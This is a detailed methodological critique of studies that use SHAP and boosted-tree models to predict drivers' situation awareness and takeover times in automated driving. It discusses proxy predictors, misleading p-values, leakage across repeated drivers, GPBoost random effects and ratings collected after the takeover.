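As in Ayoub and colleagues' study, this selection probably makes both errors look a little too low. Comparing the errors is still safer than comparing the correlations, because the correlations reported for the boosted eye-only models are inconsistent with their errors. Only the eye-only model could run in a car, because the full model needs answers that viewers gave after the clip.

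Average pupil size ranks second in the eye-only model, although Zhou and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between it and awareness, which they suggest may be due to individual differences. If the folds split the viewings at random, pupil size could also help the model identify individual viewers, much as mean age may have helped Ayoub and colleagues' model identify studies. Age, which ranks tenth in the full model, could work the same way, since the 32 viewers were all between 22 and 29 and only a few shared each age.

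### One viewing with two explanations

Zhou and colleagues explain the same viewing of a 20-second clip with both models:

| | Full model | Eye-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| SHAP value of 7 rear-mirror fixations | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| SHAP value of 26 road fixations | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Predicted awareness | 0.695 | 0.727 |
| Actual awareness | 0.747 | 0.747 |

The viewer looked at the mirror seven times in both cases, but the SHAP value of those fixations doubled. An invented example with similar numbers shows why a SHAP value depends on the model's other predictors.

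Suppose half of the clips are long. A long clip raises the awareness score by 0.20, and many mirror fixations raise it by 0.04. Viewers make many mirror fixations in 60% of the long clips and 40% of the short ones. In a model with both predictors, many mirror fixations get an interventional SHAP value of +0.02, half of their effect.

The researcher then removes clip length and retrains the model. Viewings with many mirror fixations score 0.08 higher on average than the rest. The fixations account for 0.04 of this difference. Clip length accounts for the other 0.04, because a long clip adds 0.2 to the score and 60% of these viewings are of long clips, compared with 40% of the rest (0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04). The SHAP value of many mirror fixations is now +0.04.

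Looking in the mirror helps viewers equally in both cases. The second model is also right, since 0.08 is the correct difference for predicting awareness without knowing the clip length. But its SHAP value combines the benefit of looking in the mirror with the benefit of having more time.

The total SHAP value of a group of related predictors can differ between models, because credit does not always just move within the group. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) describes a test in which researchers added two redundant and two irrelevant predictors to the inputs of a neural network, without changing the rule that produced the outcome. The SHAP values changed substantially, and adding up the parts did not recover the original values.

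### Fixation counts as a clock

The eye-only model omits clip length, the top predictor in the full model. Fixation counts could partly replace it, because people who watch for longer make more fixations.

In the viewing being explained, the average fixation lasted 406 milliseconds, so the 33 fixations on the road and the mirror took about 13.4 seconds. That is too long for a 12-second clip, so the clip must have lasted 20 seconds. The clip length can therefore be inferred from the eye measures, even though it is not among the predictors.

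A rough clue to clip length would be enough for most viewings. In the full model, a one-second clip lowers predicted awareness by 0.02 to 0.09, while clips of three seconds or more differ little in their effect. Lu and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came between one and three seconds. The eye-only model therefore mainly needs to distinguish one-second clips from longer ones. Seven mirror fixations of average length would not fit into one second, so a count that high suggests a longer clip.

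The changes in the ranking also suggest that some eye measures carry information about clip length. The longest fixation ranks 14th in the full model but third in the eye-only model, which leaves out clip length. This measure is partly tied to clip length because no fixation can last longer than its clip. Variation in fixation length and pupil size did not make the full model's top 14, but they rank fourth and fifth in the eye-only model. However, that model also lacks decision time, rated difficulty and other predictors, so the missing clip length may not explain all of these changes.

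The result for fixations on the road is harder to explain by clip length. These fixations also accumulate over time, yet more of them went with lower predicted awareness in both models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that looking at the road leaves less time for the mirrors, which makes sense for clips of the same length. Road fixations may therefore have a negative association of their own while also carrying some positive information about clip length. If so, removing clip length should raise their SHAP value. In the explained viewing it did rise, from −0.03 to −0.02, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single viewing and the values are rounded.

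Mirror fixations probably aren't just a proxy for clip length either, since they still get positive SHAP values in the full model, which includes clip length. But a predictor can receive credit without adding any information, as the vibrating seat did under conditional SHAP values. In an example in *MinShap* (2026), such a predictor gets 28% of the total credit.

The experiment itself provides better evidence. At the end of the one-second clips, 48% of viewers were looking in the mirror when there was no hazard, but only 10% when the car ahead had stopped. They also placed the cars less accurately when there was a hazard. Clip length can't explain this difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hazard kept viewers from checking the mirror, but it could also have disturbed their memory of the scene in other ways.

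Adding clip length to the nine eye measures and retraining the model would show how much of the mirror measure's SHAP importance depends on clip length. Another option is to train the model on clips of a single length. Both are feasible because the experiment's data and the model's code are public. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which concerns students using tutoring software, instead removes the top-ranked predictors, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. That test would not settle the question here, because removing a good substitute for clip length would also reduce accuracy.

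A real car can measure the time since the takeover request, so its designers can give the model this number directly instead of having it inferred from fixations. The effect of time is also better established than that of any eye measure, because every viewer saw clips of every length in random order. However, clips of different lengths also differed in other ways. The 20-second clips had six surrounding cars instead of the usual five, and only clips of up to nine seconds contained hazards.

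### P-values that do not test behaviour

Zhou and colleagues also report the correlation between each predictor's values and its SHAP values. For rear-mirror fixations in the full model, this is 0.745, with a p-value of .000. The correlations are statistically significant for 13 of the 14 predictors in the full model and all nine in the eye-only model. They are weaker evidence that these predictors are related to awareness than they may seem.

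But the calculation does not use anyone's actual awareness, because SHAP values depend on the trained model and the predictors. If all 1,056 awareness scores were replaced with random numbers after training, every correlation and p-value would stay the same. This is still true when the SHAP values are computed on held-out viewings, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that each explanation comes from a model that had not trained on that viewing.

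*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that in a linear model with independent predictors, a predictor's SHAP value depends only on how far the predictor is from its average. Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression to random awareness scores and, by chance, gets a slope of 0.0001 per mirror fixation. The SHAP value is then 0.0001 × (number of fixations − average number). Its correlation with the number of fixations is exactly 1, with a p-value of practically zero, even though the awareness scores are random.

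Tree models are less regular, so the correlations are below 1. But with 1,056 viewings, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough for a p-value below 0.05. This calculation treats the viewings as independent, although they come from only 32 people.

These correlations also do not measure importance. They measure how closely the SHAP values follow a straight line (or, for ranked data, a steady rise or fall), however small those values are. Road fixations have one of the strongest correlations in the full model, at −0.771, but rank only 11th by SHAP value. Whether the viewer made the correct decision ranks second, with a correlation of 0.292.

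For average pupil size, the correlation is +0.158 in the full model and −0.232 in the eye-only model, both with a p-value of .000. Both models used pupil data from the same viewers, so the sign depends on the model and doesn't establish how pupil size relates to awareness.

The sign also depends on how the researchers coded the predictor. Zhou and colleagues write that viewers who decided to take over had better awareness, and say they coded this decision as 1. But in their list of predictors, 1 stands for "no need to take over". If the list is right, the plot supports the opposite conclusion.

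Statistical inference about SHAP is possible but requires more work. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) found no existing way to calculate a confidence interval for the mean absolute SHAP value when the aim is to explain the data rather than a model. Simply inserting a trained model into the formula gives a biased estimate, so they derived a correction.

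Their method would be hard to apply to the viewing data. It assumes that combining predictor values from different cases always gives a possible case, but some combinations would be impossible here, such as 26 road fixations in one second. The method would also need to account for repeated viewings by the same person. A simpler way to test the mirror result would be to compare actual awareness after many and few mirror fixations in clips of the same length, and to estimate the uncertainty by resampling people rather than individual viewings. This would test the association directly, though people who check the mirror often may differ in other ways.

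### Viewing time in a Korean experiment

*Modeling Drivers' Situation Awareness During Takeover Using Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2026) also used SHAP to explain predictions of awareness, in a study of 39 participants in South Korea. The researchers measured awareness with questions about the traffic scene (SAGAT) and participants' own ratings (SART). The strongest predictors included the total number of fixations, the total time spent looking, and the number of switches.

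All of these measures tend to increase with viewing time. *Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025), which probably describes the same experiment, had 39 participants who viewed each scene for three seconds, ten seconds or as long as they wanted. The three-second condition limited total looking time to three seconds, and participants rated their awareness lower in it than in the other two conditions. A model without viewing time as a predictor could therefore rank total looking time highly just because it separates the three-second condition from the others.

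Without a time limit, participants viewed the scene for 10 to 13 seconds on average, and longest in heavy traffic and in cities. Yet they scored best on the questions when they had exactly ten seconds. A long viewing time can mean that the participant had plenty of time or that the scene was hard to understand. Pooling the conditions mixes these two causes, so the predictors need to include the time condition and the type of scene.

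Zhou's group has since moved from video clips to simulated drives with takeover requests. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), the researchers took eye, heart and skin measurements from 67 participants and used SHAP to choose 12 predictors. This setting is closer to a real takeover, but choosing predictors by SHAP does not show whether they are proxies for something else.

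### Gaze before the takeover request

Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, studied an earlier period, the five seconds before the takeover request, when participants were watching videos or reading news and sending messages. The study sorted the time until they pressed the takeover button into classes, and LightGBM predicted the class with an accuracy of 0.818. An awareness score contributed most, at 29.4%.

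The paper doesn't mention SHAP or explain how this percentage was calculated. It could come from LightGBM's built-in importance measure, which by default counts how often the trees split on a predictor. That measure tends to favour predictors with many values over those with only two, such as gender.

Wan and colleagues did not test awareness directly but calculated the awareness score from pupil area, fixation duration and the duration of saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations. They gave the three measures roughly equal weights, but the printed formula applies these weights to the raw values. Pupil area varies by about 27 units and the two durations by less than 0.3 seconds each, so if they used the formula as printed, almost all of the variation in the score comes from pupil area.

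They also counted longer fixations as a sign of lower awareness, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that longer fixations generally went with higher predicted awareness. The two do not necessarily conflict, because a long fixation before the request may be on a news article, while the viewers in Delft were watching traffic.

The accuracy was measured on very few trials. After excluding unusable recordings, Wan and colleagues had 108 trials from 27 people and randomly held out 20%, or about 22, for testing. With 22 trials, the best model's accuracy of 0.818 means 18 correct predictions, and the second-best model made 16. All seven models' accuracies are multiples of 1/11, which would be a coincidence with 22 trials, so the test set may have contained only 11. Because the split was random, most people in the test set probably also had trials in the training data.

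The published scores also suggest that the classes were very uneven. The precision, recall and F1 scores of all seven models match a test set in which nine of every 11 trials belonged to the same class. Always predicting that class would then be right 81.8% of the time, as often as LightGBM. LightGBM would still have a better F1 score (0.837 compared with 0.736) because it also identified the rarer class.

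The takeover situation and the type of task ranked second and third, contributing 17.7% and 16.5%. Wan and colleagues had varied both experimentally and found no significant effect of either on reaction time. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, but a model's use of a predictor is not evidence that the predictor had an effect. Wan and colleagues describe their results as predictive rather than causal.

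## Driver profiles and repeated takeovers by the same people

A driver's age, training and experience stay the same from one takeover to the next, unlike gaze or traffic. When a dataset contains several takeovers per driver, a model can use these characteristics to learn how older or better-trained drivers tend to respond, or to identify each driver and predict that person's average response. SHAP may assign the characteristics the same importance in both cases, but identifying individuals doesn't help the model predict takeovers by drivers who weren't in its training data.

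In *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on 105 takeovers by 33 drivers and found that advanced driver training was the strongest predictor of reaction time. Driver-monitoring systems mostly use the same thresholds for everyone, such as a warning after two seconds of looking away. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that these systems should adapt to the individual.

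### The Leeds experiment

The 34 participants in a moving-base simulator study in Leeds included 15 night-shift workers and 12 people with advanced training, such as police officers and firefighters. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, so the drivers had to watch the road. Each drive had ten periods of automation. During some of them, a grey screen repeatedly blocked the view for three seconds at a time, or the driver had to repeat numbers from memory, or both. The most urgent takeover requests came three or four seconds before a collision.

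The model predicts the time from the request to the first turn of the wheel or press of the brake. Its predictors are gaze measures from the five seconds before the request, the driver's characteristics, and circumstances such as the time to collision and how many events the driver had already experienced.

In five-fold cross-validation, the mean absolute error was 0.275 seconds, which Gonçalves and colleagues point out is less than 10% of the time to collision. The variation in reaction times is a better comparison. Their RMSE of 0.343 seconds and R² of 0.444 imply that reaction times had a standard deviation of about 0.46 seconds, which is the RMSE of always predicting the average.

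They also write that the model explains 35% of the variance, which does not fit the R². Their metrics include the explained variance score, which, unlike R², ignores a constant error in the predictions. But for the same predictions, explained variance can't be lower than R², so the two figures probably come from different versions of the model.

### What the ranking supports

| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value (s) | Same in all of a driver's takeovers |
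|---|---|---|
| Advanced training | 0.215 | yes |
| Blink measure of fatigue | 0.126 | no |
| Order of the event | 0.093 | no |
| Driving experience | 0.089 | yes |
| Age | 0.078 | yes |
| Time looking at the road | 0.077 | no |
| Sideways spread of gaze | 0.069 | no |

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that training, experience and age matter more than gaze, but the table supports this only for training. The blink measure ranks above experience and age, and time spent looking at the road ranks about the same as age.

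Training has a large mean absolute SHAP value, 0.215. If training is a yes-or-no predictor that interacts little with the others, the model's predictions for trained and untrained drivers differ by about 0.47 seconds, as much as the standard deviation of all the reaction times. The published chart shows only the size of the values, so it doesn't show which group was faster.

The effect of event order is probably due to practice. This agrees with the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, in which drivers took over one second faster the second time.

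Gonçalves and colleagues call the study work in progress and describe the model as a tool for analysis rather than a generalisable predictor. They say it is unclear how the predictors relate to other variables in the real world, and they recommend a comparison with linear regression. These caveats are sensible, but a recommendation to car makers is about drivers outside the experiment, so it depends on whether the pattern generalises.

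### Predictors removed by shuffling

Before calculating the SHAP values, Gonçalves and colleagues removed six predictors using permutation importance, the shuffling method that Molnar and colleagues applied to bike rentals. Unlike SHAP, permutation importance uses the actual outcomes. A score of zero or below means the model predicted at least as well when the predictor's values were shuffled.

The six variables were gender, a running score of visual distraction, gaze entropy (a measure of how widely the gaze is spread, often used as a sign of mental load) and the time spent looking at each of three mirrors. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that mental load may not be directly related to takeover performance, and note that their mirror result conflicts with earlier research.

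Neither result is strong evidence that these things don't matter. A driver who spends more of the five seconds looking at the road has less time for the mirrors, so the model can recover some of the shuffled information from the unshuffled predictors. Each fold also contains only 21 test takeovers, so a weak but real predictor can easily score below zero by chance.

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a model is identifying individual drivers either. If the model uses age to identify drivers and the same drivers are in the training and test data, shuffling age makes them harder to identify and the error rises. Age then looks important even if it wouldn't help predict takeovers by new drivers.

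### How a model recognises a driver

An invented dataset of four drivers with three takeovers each shows the problem. Age is the only predictor, and the model is a tree with enough splits to separate all four ages.

| Age | Reaction times (s) | Predictions with the driver's other takeovers in training (s) | Prediction with the whole driver held out (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.15 to 1.25 | 1.9 |
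| 31 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.85 to 1.95 | 1.2 |
| 38 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.15 to 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 52 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.85 to 1.95 | 1.2 |

If the researcher holds out one takeover at a time, the tree predicts it from the same driver's other two, with a mean error of 0.1 seconds. The mean error rises to 0.7 seconds if the researcher holds out a whole driver, because the tree then predicts from other drivers of similar age. Always predicting the overall average of 1.55 seconds would be more accurate, with an error of 0.35 seconds.

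In a tree trained on all 12 takeovers, age has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.35 seconds. That value is the same however the researcher tests the tree, so it can't show whether age helps predict takeovers by a fifth driver.

The 33 Leeds drivers were between 22 and 56 years old, a range of 35 possible ages. Most of them probably have a unique combination of age, years of driving and advanced training. Gonçalves and colleagues do not state whether they kept each driver's takeovers in the same fold.

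If takeovers were assigned to folds at random, most test takeovers had others by the same driver in the training data. The 33 drivers contributed 105 takeovers, an average of 3.18 each, so a given takeover has about 2.18 others by the same driver. Each fold holds 21 takeovers, which leaves 84 for training, so each of the 104 takeovers other than the one being tested has an 84/104 chance of being in the training data. On average, then, the training data contain 2.18 × 84/104, or about 1.8, other takeovers by the same driver. For a driver with exactly three takeovers, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 96%. The same weakness arises when conditions from one study appear in both the training and test data.

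Splitting records at random instead of by person can make a model look much more accurate. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained random forests to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of up to 30 people. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2%. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with the most training data.

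Driving data can identify people too. *Once a driver, always a driver*, by de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), reports that people's manual driving style persists when they take over from automation. *TEMPEST* (2026) presents a neural network built to identify drivers from their driving, and includes random cross-validation only to illustrate the leakage.

Recognition of individual drivers is a less convincing explanation for the importance SHAP assigns to training. About a dozen drivers share the "trained" label, so it can't identify a driver unless the trees combine it with age or experience. If drivers' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the difference between 12 trained and 21 untrained drivers has a standard error of about 0.11 seconds. An actual difference of 0.47 seconds would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. But some of the trained drivers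 may also have worked nights, so training could overlap with fatigue, and whether training itself makes people faster is a separate causal question.

### Splitting by driver

A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping all takeovers by some drivers out of training. They would train one model with the driver characteristics and another without them, then compare the models' errors on the held-out drivers. If the characteristics lower the error, they carry information about new drivers. If they help only when takeovers are split at random, the model was mostly using them to identify individual drivers.

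Gonçalves and colleagues link to their code and data on GitHub, so the first step is to check how they made the folds. In scikit-learn, a common Python library, GroupKFold keeps all of a driver's takeovers in one fold, while KFold ignores who the driver is. By default, KFold cuts the table into consecutive blocks without shuffling. If the table is sorted by driver, five blocks would split at most four drivers between folds, and the published error would already be close to the error for new drivers.

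Another test keeps the random split. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, shuffled diagnoses of Parkinson's disease among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. A model can't learn about the disease from such labels, but it can still learn to recognize each person. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUC under shuffled labels was typically about 0.95, no worse than with the real diagnoses. With finger-tapping data, also from 22 people, the AUC was clearly higher with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease.

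Their method needs one label per person, but a driver's reaction times vary between takeovers. The driver's characteristics stay the same, so a takeover researcher could shuffle those instead. Each driver would get another driver's age, experience and training as a set and keep it for every takeover. If the retrained model did as well as before on random folds, it would be using the characteristics only to identify individual drivers.

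Splitting by driver has drawbacks. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* objects that a split based on identity is no longer independent of the data, so the training and test groups may differ systematically. With 33 drivers, one fold could by chance contain half of the trained ones, leaving few for the model to learn from when that fold is held out. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that splitting by person can make a model look worse for this reason, but they found that this didn't explain the whole gap, and they recommend recruiting more people. A takeover researcher can also repeat the split many times and spread the trained drivers evenly over the folds. Reporting each driver's error separately also helps because pooled results hide the spread between people, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out.

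Kim and Jo did hold out whole drivers, so their results give some idea of what to expect. Using only the driver's task and gaze, they classified 60% of the 78 takeovers correctly. Adding age raised this to 64%, or three more takeovers. Adding years of driving to a model that already had age and one questionnaire item lowered accuracy from 76% to 74%. These differences are too small to rule out a benefit, and Kim and Jo did not record advanced training. Still, the results are consistent with the very small contribution of driver traits in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

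The right split also depends on how the car will use the model. Saeb and colleagues distinguish models for new people from personal models, which researchers should test on later records of the same person. A car that has recorded twenty takeovers by its owner could estimate that owner's usual reaction time without data on their age or training. So the advice to adapt to the individual might be right even if the Leeds model only learned to recognise individual drivers, but the car would need records of the driver's earlier takeovers rather than a profile.

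### A separate effect for each person

Another option is to give the model information about which takeovers came from the same person. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can matter. In the study, 20 people sat through about an hour of uneventful automated driving in a Ford simulator. A model used 11 predictors, including heart rate, breathing and posture, to predict PERCLOS for each second. PERCLOS is the percentage of the past minute in which the eyelids covered more than 80% of the pupil.

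They first used XGBoost with ten-fold cross-validation. With the five predictors that SHAP ranked highest, the RMSE was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 26.4 for linear regression with all 11 predictors. They don't mention keeping each person's samples, or each stretch of time, in the same fold. The data are 58,846 one-second samples, and the PERCLOS values of two neighbouring samples are calculated from 60-second windows that share 59 seconds. If the folds were random, 99% of the test samples had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The model could then do very well by estimating values between neighbouring seconds, which is much easier than estimating the fatigue of a driver who isn't in the training data.

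Repeated takeovers by the same people also affect how to read the SHAP plots. Average heart rate ranked first, and its SHAP values fell steeply between 50 and 55 beats per minute. Zhou and colleagues note that music has raised heart rates by about three beats per minute, and suggest that this could lower PERCLOS by as much as 40 points. But resting heart rate differs between people, and probably few of the 20 drivers had one that low, so the steep fall could reflect the difference between a sleepy person with a slow heart and a more alert person with a slightly faster one. Zhou and colleagues computed the SHAP values on test folds to make them more general, but this doesn't help if the same people are in the training folds.

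In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues replaced XGBoost with GPBoost to account for repeated measurements of the same people, and the RMSE fell to 2.965. Sigrist (2020), in *Gaussian Process Boosting*, describes the method. For takeover j by driver i, the model is

yᵢⱼ = F(xᵢⱼ) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where F is the sum of the boosted trees, bᵢ is a constant for the driver, called a random effect, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. GPBoost assumes that the random effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. In each round, it estimates how much drivers vary (a standard deviation σ_b) and how much takeovers vary around the driver's own level (σ), and then adds a tree.

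With n takeovers by a driver, the estimate of that driver's effect is

nσ_b² / (nσ_b² + σ²) × the driver's average residual

The residual is the actual time minus the trees' prediction. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3 seconds and a driver's three takeovers were on average 0.4 seconds slower than the trees predict. The fraction is 0.75, so the estimated effect is 0.3 seconds, and the method attributes the remaining 0.1 seconds to chance. For a new driver, n is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

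The random effects also change what the trees learn. With the same standard deviations, the average of three takeovers by one driver has a variance of 0.09 + 0.09/3 = 0.12, while the average of one takeover from each of three drivers has a variance of 0.18/3 = 0.06. Three takeovers by one driver therefore provide half as much information about the effect of a factor such as training as three takeovers by different drivers. GPBoost accounts for this when it fits each tree, whereas ordinary boosting treats all takeovers as independent.

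A simpler alternative is to give XGBoost the driver's identity as another predictor. Sigrist expects this to be less efficient, and notes that boosted trees have difficulty with categorical variables that have many values. It would also make the SHAP values harder to interpret, because some of the contribution of age, experience and training, which are all fixed for each driver, could be attributed to identity instead.

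### What SHAP explains in a GPBoost model

SHAP applied to the trees of a GPBoost model explains their output, F, but not the random effects. If the trees predict 1.5 seconds for a driver whose estimated random effect is +0.3 seconds, the full prediction is 1.8 seconds, but the base value and SHAP values add up to 1.5. The remaining 0.3 seconds is how much slower this driver usually is than the trees predict, and SHAP doesn't attribute it to any predictor.

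This should make the heart-rate plot more useful for the fatigue data. If one person has a low heart rate and is sleepy throughout, the random effect can absorb that constant difference. The SHAP values for heart rate then mainly reflect how PERCLOS changes with heart rate within a person's drive, which is closer to what the designer of an alertness system wants to know.

The separation isn't complete, because a tree can still isolate one driver by an exact age, although this improves the fit less when the random effect already captures that driver's average. Choosing the number of trees by their error on held-out drivers would discourage this further. A constant per person also doesn't account for neighbouring seconds being nearly identical. Sigrist's method can add a separate process over time for each person to model this. The lower RMSE in the journal version still wouldn't show how well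 the model predicts fatigue in a 21st person, whose random effect is unknown.

GPBoost would be a useful second analysis of the Leeds data. If training kept most of its 0.215-second contribution while age and experience lost theirs, the trained drivers probably did differ as a group, and the original model probably used age and experience mainly to identify individual drivers.

### Driving style and unseen drivers in recent studies

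Researchers can also describe drivers by type. Shao and colleagues compared aggressive and cautious drivers, giving driving style to a CatBoost model and using an interpretability analysis to assess what affected takeovers. A driving style shared by many people is harder to use to identify an individual than an exact age. But the model's workload measure comes from eye movements, which may differ enough between people to identify them, so splitting the data by driver would still be worthwhile.

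Some researchers already use unseen drivers as the main test. *BATON* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting when drivers on real roads hand control to the automation or take it back. It trains models on 104 drivers and tests them on 20 others, and provides a random split only for reference. Almost all of these people drove their own cars, so a model may do badly on new drivers because their cars are also new to it. The benchmark therefore includes a separate test on unseen vehicle models. In a simulator, where everyone drives the same car, a rise in error on held-out drivers is easier to attribute to the drivers.

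## Predictors recorded during or after the takeover

Some predictors, unlike a driver's age or training, can be recorded only after the car requests a takeover. How hard the driver brakes is recorded during the takeover, and how difficult the driver found it is recorded afterward. Such predictors can make a model much more accurate, and SHAP will then rank them highly. But a car can't use them to decide how early to warn the driver, and some may be results of a slow takeover rather than causes of it.

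### Traits, awareness and spare capacity

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of predictors in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They used data from their Delft simulator experiment with the seven-second time budget, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times. The experiment combined three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task. After they removed invalid and incomplete records, 466 takeovers remained.

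The driver traits include age, driving experience, trust in the automation and self-described takeover style. The situation awareness group contains drivers' eye movements in the 30 seconds before the request and their ratings of things such as their own alertness. The capacity group contains drivers' ratings of their spare capacity (capability minus demand) and their eye movements from the request to the end of the lane change.

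For takeover time, XGBoost had an RMSE of 1.308 seconds with traits alone, 1.235 with traits and awareness, 1.154 with traits and capacity, and 1.125 with all three groups. Traits alone were almost no better than always predicting the average, which would give an RMSE of about 1.31 seconds according to figures Liang and colleagues report in a companion article on the same experiment. Compared with that baseline, traits and capacity explain roughly 22% of the variation in takeover time, and all three groups explain 26%.

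Takeover time was one of ten outcomes. The table shows how much the RMSE fell for each when Liang and colleagues added predictors to the traits:

| Outcome | Adding awareness | Adding capacity | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the manual-mode button | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Wish for more time | 0% | 4% | 4% |
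| Perceived risk | 13% | 26% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16% | 37% | 37% |
| Minimum time to collision | −1% | 3% | 3% |
| Maximum steering angle | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Maximum acceleration | 1% | 14% | 13% |
| Maximum deceleration | 3% | 13% | 13% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that reflexive responses, such as looking up and pressing the button, depend mostly on situation awareness, while deliberate ones, such as beginning to steer or brake, depend more on spare capacity. They also conclude that spare capacity largely determines takeover quality. Minimum time to collision, the quality measure closest to crash risk, is an exception, because neither group of predictors significantly reduced the error in predicting it.

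The paper lists three limitations. The experiment took place in a simulator, and the analysis did not fully explore how the predictors interact or examine how awareness and capacity correlate. The paper doesn't discuss when each predictor was measured, although the timing could explain much of the pattern.

### What the group comparison adds to a SHAP plot

Comparing errors uses the actual outcomes, so it shows how much a group of predictors adds to the others. Awareness lowered the error for takeover time by 0.073 seconds when added to traits alone, but by only 0.029 seconds when the model already had capacity. Capacity lowered it by 0.154 seconds when added to traits alone and by 0.110 seconds when the model already had awareness. The 0.044-second difference in both cases comes from information the two groups share.

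A SHAP plot of the full model would split the contribution of this shared information between the groups, and a reader could not separate it from the rest of each group's contribution. A SHAP plot also does not show whether the model predicts well. A plot of the traits-only model would still rank all the traits, although that model predicts takeover time no better than using the average takeover time as the prediction.

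Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a random forest and LightGBM, and capacity again helped more than awareness. They describe the effect of awareness on takeover time as negligible once capacity is in the model, because the further reduction in error with XGBoost was not statistically significant. This is probably too strong, since adding awareness to traits and capacity lowered LightGBM's error by 5%, from 1.214 to 1.156 seconds.

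The group comparison can't show why a predictor is informative. If the takeover itself influenced a predictor, that predictor lowers the held-out error just as a cause would.

### Ratings given after the takeover

Drivers rated their capacity after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone, but the questions are about the moment when they began to take over. Liang and colleagues print the questions in their companion article. One capability item is "I responded to the takeover request promptly", and one demand item is "The time left for me to take over car control was short".

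Both questions come close to asking for the takeover time. Every driver had seven seconds, so the later a driver began to steer, the less time was left. A driver who began after five seconds had only two left and so had good reason to agree that little time was left, an answer that lowers the capacity score.

An invented extreme case shows what this could do to a model. Suppose drivers rate their capacity purely by how fast they have just been:

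| Takeover time (s) | Capacity rating afterwards | Predicted time (s) | SHAP value of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

A model that subtracts the rating from 5.5 predicts every time exactly. It would also predict exactly for new drivers who rate themselves the same way, so testing it on held-out drivers would not reveal the problem. The SHAP plot would show low capacity ratings raising the predicted takeover time, as the plot by Liang and colleagues does. But the ratings came after the takeovers and had no effect on them, and making drivers feel more capable would not make them take over faster.

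The real association is much weaker, with capacity alone explaining 13% of the variation in takeover time. In the companion article, average takeover time falls by 0.33 seconds for each additional point of capacity, and the correlation between capacity level and the average time at that level is −0.98. Averaging hides the spread between individual takeovers. For individual takeovers, the correlation between the capacity model's predictions and the actual times was only 0.40.

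It is uncertain how much of this association arises because slow takeovers lead drivers to give low ratings. Capacity hardly helped to predict how quickly drivers looked at the road or pressed the button. This suggests that slow takeovers are not the whole explanation, because a driver who was slow to do either would presumably also feel slow. But drivers may judge their promptness mainly by when they began to steer.

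The problem is probably worst for satisfaction, where adding capacity as a predictor reduced the error by 37%. Drivers rated their capacity and satisfaction after the same takeover, and someone who agreed with "I could change lanes fluently in this situation" was likely to be satisfied with their performance. The braking result is also ambiguous. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with low capacity braked harder, but braking hard may also lead drivers to give a low rating for how well they could adjust their speed.

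The takeovers may have influenced even the trait measures, because drivers described their takeover skill and style after all nine takeovers, with items such as "I reacted to takeover requests fast". This matters little for takeover time, which the traits barely predict. Drivers gave their age in the same questionnaire, but a takeover can't change it.

The takeover-time model also includes capability and demand alongside capacity, which equals capability minus demand. A model that subtracts 0.3 seconds per point of capacity therefore makes the same predictions as one that subtracts 0.3 seconds per point of capability and adds 0.3 seconds per point of demand. Because the predictors are redundant, their ranking depends partly on which of them the trees happened to use. This weakens Liang and colleagues' inference from capability's top rank that drivers' assessment of their own ability explains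 takeover time best.

### Eye movements during the takeover

Drivers with longer takeover times looked at the side mirrors more often and spent more time looking at the text alert and the takeover button. Liang and colleagues treat these as signs of low capacity. But they measured glances from the request to the end of the lane change, so a driver who waits four seconds before acting has more time for them than one who acts after two. Fixation counts in the Delft video study were similarly linked to clip length.

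The time until the driver first looks at the road is both an outcome and, as one of the eye measures of capacity, a predictor. Liang and colleagues must have left it out of the predictors when it was the outcome, because otherwise the prediction error would have been close to zero.

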